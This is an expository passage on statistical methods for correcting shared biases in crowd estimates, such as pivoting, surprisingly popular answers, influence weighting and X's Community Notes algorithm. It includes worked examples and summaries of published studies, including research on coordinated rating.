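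Whether the method would work for a bias like the wish for green dots depends on what people know about one another. In the model of the dot task, people who are paid for green and judge alone say green 56 percent of the time when there are 49 green dots and 71 percent when there are 51. If they know both figures, they predict that the share of people saying green will fall between the two. With 49 green dots, green then gets fewer votes than predicted, and blue correctly wins. But if they assume that other people have no bias, they predict that about 55 percent will say green. With 49 green dots, green then gets slightly more votes than predicted and wrongly wins.

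The method also fails when the group's evidence is misleading. Prelec and colleagues claim only that it finds the best answer given that evidence. On controversial questions, people could manipulate the result by predicting little support for the answer they favor, so the researchers suggest paying for honest predictions.

### Pivoting away from shared information

*Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information Is Shared* (Palley and Soll, 2019) applies a related idea to numerical estimates. Each person gives an estimate and predicts the average of everyone else's. The method, called *pivoting*, then moves the group's average estimate away from the average prediction.

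For example, suppose a coin lands heads half the time. Everyone sees the same ten flips, of which three are heads, and each person also sees ten private flips. Across a large crowd, the private flips average 50 percent heads. Each person gives the two samples equal weight, so the average estimate is 40 percent. Adding more people doesn't correct this error, because the same shared flips lower the average no matter how large the crowd is.

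When people predict others' estimates, they know that the others also saw the shared flips, but they have to guess what the others' private flips showed. Their best guess is their own estimate of the coin, which averages 40 percent. The average prediction is therefore halfway between 30 and 40, or 35 percent. It is closer to the shared evidence than the average estimate is, so the gap between the two shows the direction of the error. The *minimal pivot* adds the gap to the average estimate once:

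40 + (40 − 35) = 45

Rilling (2024), in *Neutral Pivoting*, proposed adding it twice, which in this case gives exactly 50. The ideal correction for a large crowd is

average estimate + gap / (*p* × *w*)

where *p* is the share of people who have private information and *w* is the weight they give it. Here *p* is 1 and *w* is 1/2. If everyone had seen 30 shared flips instead of ten, again with 30 percent heads, *w* would be 1/4. The average estimate would be 35 percent, and even the double correction would reach only 42.5.

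Since *p* and *w* are usually unknown, Rilling looked for a correction that is safe whatever their values. In the model, adding up to twice the gap never gives a large crowd a higher expected squared error than the simple average, but adding more sometimes does.

Rilling compared the methods on data from twelve earlier experiments. The table shows the typical error (the root mean squared error) in four of them.

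| Task | Simple average | Minimal pivot | Double correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calories in pictured food | 419 | 399 | 382 |
| Grocery prices | 8.90 | 8.32 | 7.79 |
| Coins, everyone has private flips | 7.53 | 5.34 | 5.29 |
| Coins, only some people have private flips | 12.77 | 10.74 | 9.36 |

The double correction had a smaller error than the simple average in all twelve experiments, and the difference was statistically significant in ten. It was still usually too small, since in nine of the twelve the best correction would have been more than twice the gap.

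The method is less reliable when everyone with extra information has the same extra information, because some shared evidence then remains. Palley and Soll also found that the minimal pivot helped most with coins that were nearly fair and less with coins that nearly always landed on one side.

Pivoting assumes that the gap between estimates and predictions reflects private evidence, but a bias can make this false. Suppose people who hope for green guess 55 green dots when there are 50. If they expect others to guess 55 too, the gap is zero and the estimate stays at 55. If they think others are less biased and will guess 52, the minimal pivot raises the estimate to 58 and the double correction raises it to 61, both further from the truth.

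### More weight for people who hold firm

People who resist social influence may have better information than those who yield. Madirolas and de Polavieja (2015), in *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence*, used this to reanalyze the Zurich experiment of Lorenz and colleagues. They measured how far each student moved toward the group's answer:

social weight = [log(second guess) − log(first guess)] / [log(group's answer) − log(first guess)]

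Someone who guesses 200, learns that the group's answer is 400 and changes to 283 has a social weight of 0.5. Someone who stays at 200 has a weight of 0.

Madirolas and de Polavieja then removed students one at a time, starting with the most easily influenced, and calculated the geometric mean of the remaining first guesses. Without needing to know the right answer, they looked for groups of influence-resistant students whose mean differed significantly from the whole crowd's, and combined those groups' means into one estimate.

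| Question about Switzerland | Right answer | Whole crowd's error | Resisters' error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the border with Italy | 734 km | −59% | −3% |
| Rapes registered in 2006 | 639 | −60% | −2% |
| Assaults registered in 2006 | 9,272 | −60% | about −30% |
| Inhabitants per square kilometer | 184 | −38% | no distinct group |

For the last of these questions, a second method that looked for clusters of similar people gave an error of only 4 to 7 percent. Neither method found a distinct group of resisters for the experiment's other two questions.

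Answers to the border question suggest why students who held firm might be more accurate. The most easily influenced students gave answers near 288 kilometers, roughly the length of a straight line between the ends of the border. Madirolas and de Polavieja suggest that these students used the straight line as a rough approximation, and so were willing to change their answers. Students who had pictured the winding border had a reason to reject much lower numbers. Students' self-reported confidence, on a scale from 1 to 6, was only weakly related to resistance, and selecting students by confidence did not improve the estimates.

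All four crowds guessed too low, so the results do not show that resisters are also better when a crowd guesses too high. The researchers also developed several versions of the method on the same 144 students and did not confirm them in a new experiment.

Other studies have given mixed results on whether people who resist social influence are more accurate. In the experiment by Kao and colleagues, 231 of 602 people ignored what they learned about others' guesses, and their guesses were no more accurate than those of the people who used it. But Jayles and colleagues found that students who changed their guesses less had been more accurate to begin with. The researchers attribute this partly to people changing their guesses least when they are already close to the group's average, which is often fairly close to the truth.

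Resistance can thus help to find a less biased minority if there is one, but not if the people who resist most are also the most biased, like the confident learners who pulled the mixed chains toward their own views.

### Influence that makes opposite biases cancel

If each person's bias is known, a group can do better than simply favoring its most accurate members. Tian, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Susceptibility optimization for wisdom of crowds*, studied groups whose members repeatedly revise their estimates:

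new estimate = *a* × average of contacts' estimates + (1 − *a*) × own first estimate

Here *a* is the person's susceptibility to influence. Unlike in DeGroot's model, people keep giving some weight to their first estimate unless *a* is 1. The group's final average is a weighted average of the first estimates, so its bias is the same weighted average of the individual biases. The aim is to choose each person's susceptibility so that this bias is zero.

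Suppose Jo tends to guess 30 too high and Kim 10 too low. Their simple average is 10 too high. For two people with opposite biases, the weights that cancel them are

Jo's weight = Kim's bias / (Kim's bias − Jo's bias) = −10 / −40 = 0.25

and 0.75 for Kim, since 0.25 × 30 − 0.75 × 10 = 0. One way to produce these weights is for Kim to ignore Jo while Jo moves halfway toward Kim. Jo then ends up 10 too high and Kim stays 10 too low, so their average is right although neither of them is.

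Many other combinations work too, and nobody has to be stubborn. If Jo has a susceptibility of 0.8 and Kim 0.5, Jo ends up 3.3 too high and Kim 3.3 too low. Tian and colleagues prove that exact cancellation is possible in any group with biases in both directions, provided that everyone can influence everyone else, directly or through others.

The method needs only the relative sizes of the biases. If a question doubles both errors, so that Jo is 60 too high and Kim 20 too low, the same weights still cancel them. A group could therefore measure its members' biases on questions with known answers and use the resulting weights on harder ones.

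Errors in measuring bias have a limited effect. If Kim is really 14 too low instead of 10, the weighted average is 3 too low, which is still closer than the simple average, which is 8 too high. The weights fail if biases change direction from one question to another, or if one person's bias grows much more than another's.

When everyone errs in the same direction, the biases cannot cancel, so changing who influences whom can at best give all the weight to the least biased person. If Jo's estimate were 30 too high and Kim's 10 too high, the group's estimate could come down to 10 too high but no lower. If everyone has the same bias, changing who influences whom has no effect on the group's bias.

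Tian and colleagues prove their results mathematically but do not test them on people. Sensors can be programmed to respond to one another by a chosen amount, but a person's susceptibility is much harder to set. A moderator who collects the first estimates could avoid this problem by applying the weights directly, without asking anyone to change their mind.

### How X ranks notes

The social media platform X uses a related method on a large scale. Its Community Notes program lets users add context to posts that may be misleading, and other users rate how helpful these notes are. Until February 28, 2022, a simple majority decided which notes appeared under posts. X then switched to an algorithm that favors notes that people with different viewpoints find helpful.

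Ratings count as 1 for helpful, 0.5 for somewhat helpful and 0 for not helpful. As Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Auditing the Auditors*, the algorithm models the rating that user *u* gives note *n* as

rating = μ + *h*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ × *g*ₙ

The first term is a general average, and *h*ᵤ is the user's tendency to rate all notes highly. The user's viewpoint is *f*ᵤ and the note's is *g*ₙ. Their product is positive when the viewpoints agree and negative when they clash. The remaining term, *i*ₙ, is the note's general helpfulness. The algorithm chooses the values that best fit all the ratings, with a penalty for large values.

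According to *Needs More Ratings* (2026), the system covers about 3 million notes and 1.5 million raters, and X refits the model every hour. To appear under a post, a note must have a general helpfulness score of at least 0.40 and a viewpoint score between −0.5 and 0.5, and meet some other conditions.

Suppose 80 of 100 raters have a viewpoint of 1 and the other 20 have a viewpoint of −1. The general average is 0.2, and no rater is unusually generous. If we ignore the penalty, two notes would compare as follows.

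| | Larger group's average rating | Smaller group's average rating | Overall average | General helpfulness | Note's viewpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broadly liked note | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0 |
| One-sided note | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

The one-sided note has the higher average rating, but only the broadly liked note appears. The larger group gains no advantage from its size here, because the model attributes the group's extra enthusiasm to viewpoint.

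Unlike the model behind resampling, this formula allows the same person to lean toward some notes and against others. But X still describes each person's viewpoint with a single number, which cannot show when two people agree about party politics but disagree about vaccines. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) explains that X used one number to avoid overfitting when there were few contributors.

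The penalty on general helpfulness is five times the penalty on viewpoints, so the model attributes approval to viewpoint where it can. *Needs More Ratings* points out that an additional favorable rating from someone who shares a note's viewpoint can therefore lower the note's general helpfulness and make it less likely to appear.

Notes can limit the spread of a post if they appear early. Alimohammadi and colleagues cite earlier research in which posts received about 50 percent fewer reposts when a note appeared within 12 hours, but less than 10 percent fewer when it took about 48 hours. A rule that waits for agreement across viewpoints before showing a note may therefore lose much of its benefit.

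The switch from majority rule may also have changed how people rate. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) compares the eight months before the switch with the seven months after it and reports that polarization fell. A banner announced the new rule to raters, so they could have adapted to it. The topics people posted about could also have changed, since Russia invaded Ukraine four days before the switch.

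In September 2022, X gave raters a reason to conform when it began to score users by whether their ratings matched the final decision on each note. New users needed a high enough score before they could write notes. Alimohammadi and colleagues found that the share of raters with the minority viewpoint then fell from 41.6 to 36.2 percent. Among 1,202 people who rated notes both before and after the change, the correlation between ratings and shared viewpoint fell from 0.79 to 0.53. Controversial topics also attracted relatively fewer notes.

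The researchers interpret this as people anticipating the majority's verdict. The correlation could also have weakened because people became fairer, but that would not explain why controversial topics attracted fewer notes. As an alternative, Alimohammadi and colleagues suggest giving more weight to people whose ratings are consistent once the model has accounted for their viewpoint, even if they often disagree with the majority. In their tests, this method predicted new ratings better than X's algorithm did.

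Deliberate manipulation is another weakness. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) ran X's published algorithm on simulated ratings in which a minority of users intentionally rated helpful notes low, and concluded that they can distort which notes appear. *Gaming Consensus* (2026) also studies coordinated rating, but points out that X has further safeguards outside the core algorithm, such as detecting groups of users who rate together, so a weakness in the algorithm may be harder to exploit on the platform itself.

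Columbia Journalism Review's *As tech companies further embrace community notes* describes a case in which such an attack may have succeeded. A note refuting a claim about Jacqueline Kennedy was rated "helpful" within about three hours. The person who posted the claim then asked more than 160,000 Telegram subscribers to rate the note as unhelpful, and it lost its "helpful" status after about a day. The timing does not prove that the appeal caused the change, but the investigation found that the same channel and one other had made at least twenty other appeals.

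Even without manipulation, a note that repeats a mistake both sides make can score well, because the model counts their shared bias as general helpfulness.

### The methods compared

| Method | Information needed | Can it correct a bias everyone shares? | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing selected estimates | Typical error on similar past questions | Yes, as far as the group's own guesses allow | The bias differs on the new question |
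| Recalibration | Typical error on similar past questions | Yes | The bias differs on the new question |
| Surprisingly popular answer | Votes and predictions of others' votes | Only if people allow for it in their predictions | Misleading evidence or uninformative predictions |
| Pivoting | Estimates and predictions of others' average | Only if people allow for it in their predictions | People wrongly think others are less biased |
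| Weighting by resistance | Estimates before and after social contact | No, it needs a less biased minority | The firmest people are wrong |
| Allocating influence | Direction and relative size of each person's bias | No, it needs biases in both directions | Biases change unevenly between questions |
| Community Notes | Many ratings by people with different viewpoints | No | Delay, conformity and coordinated rating |
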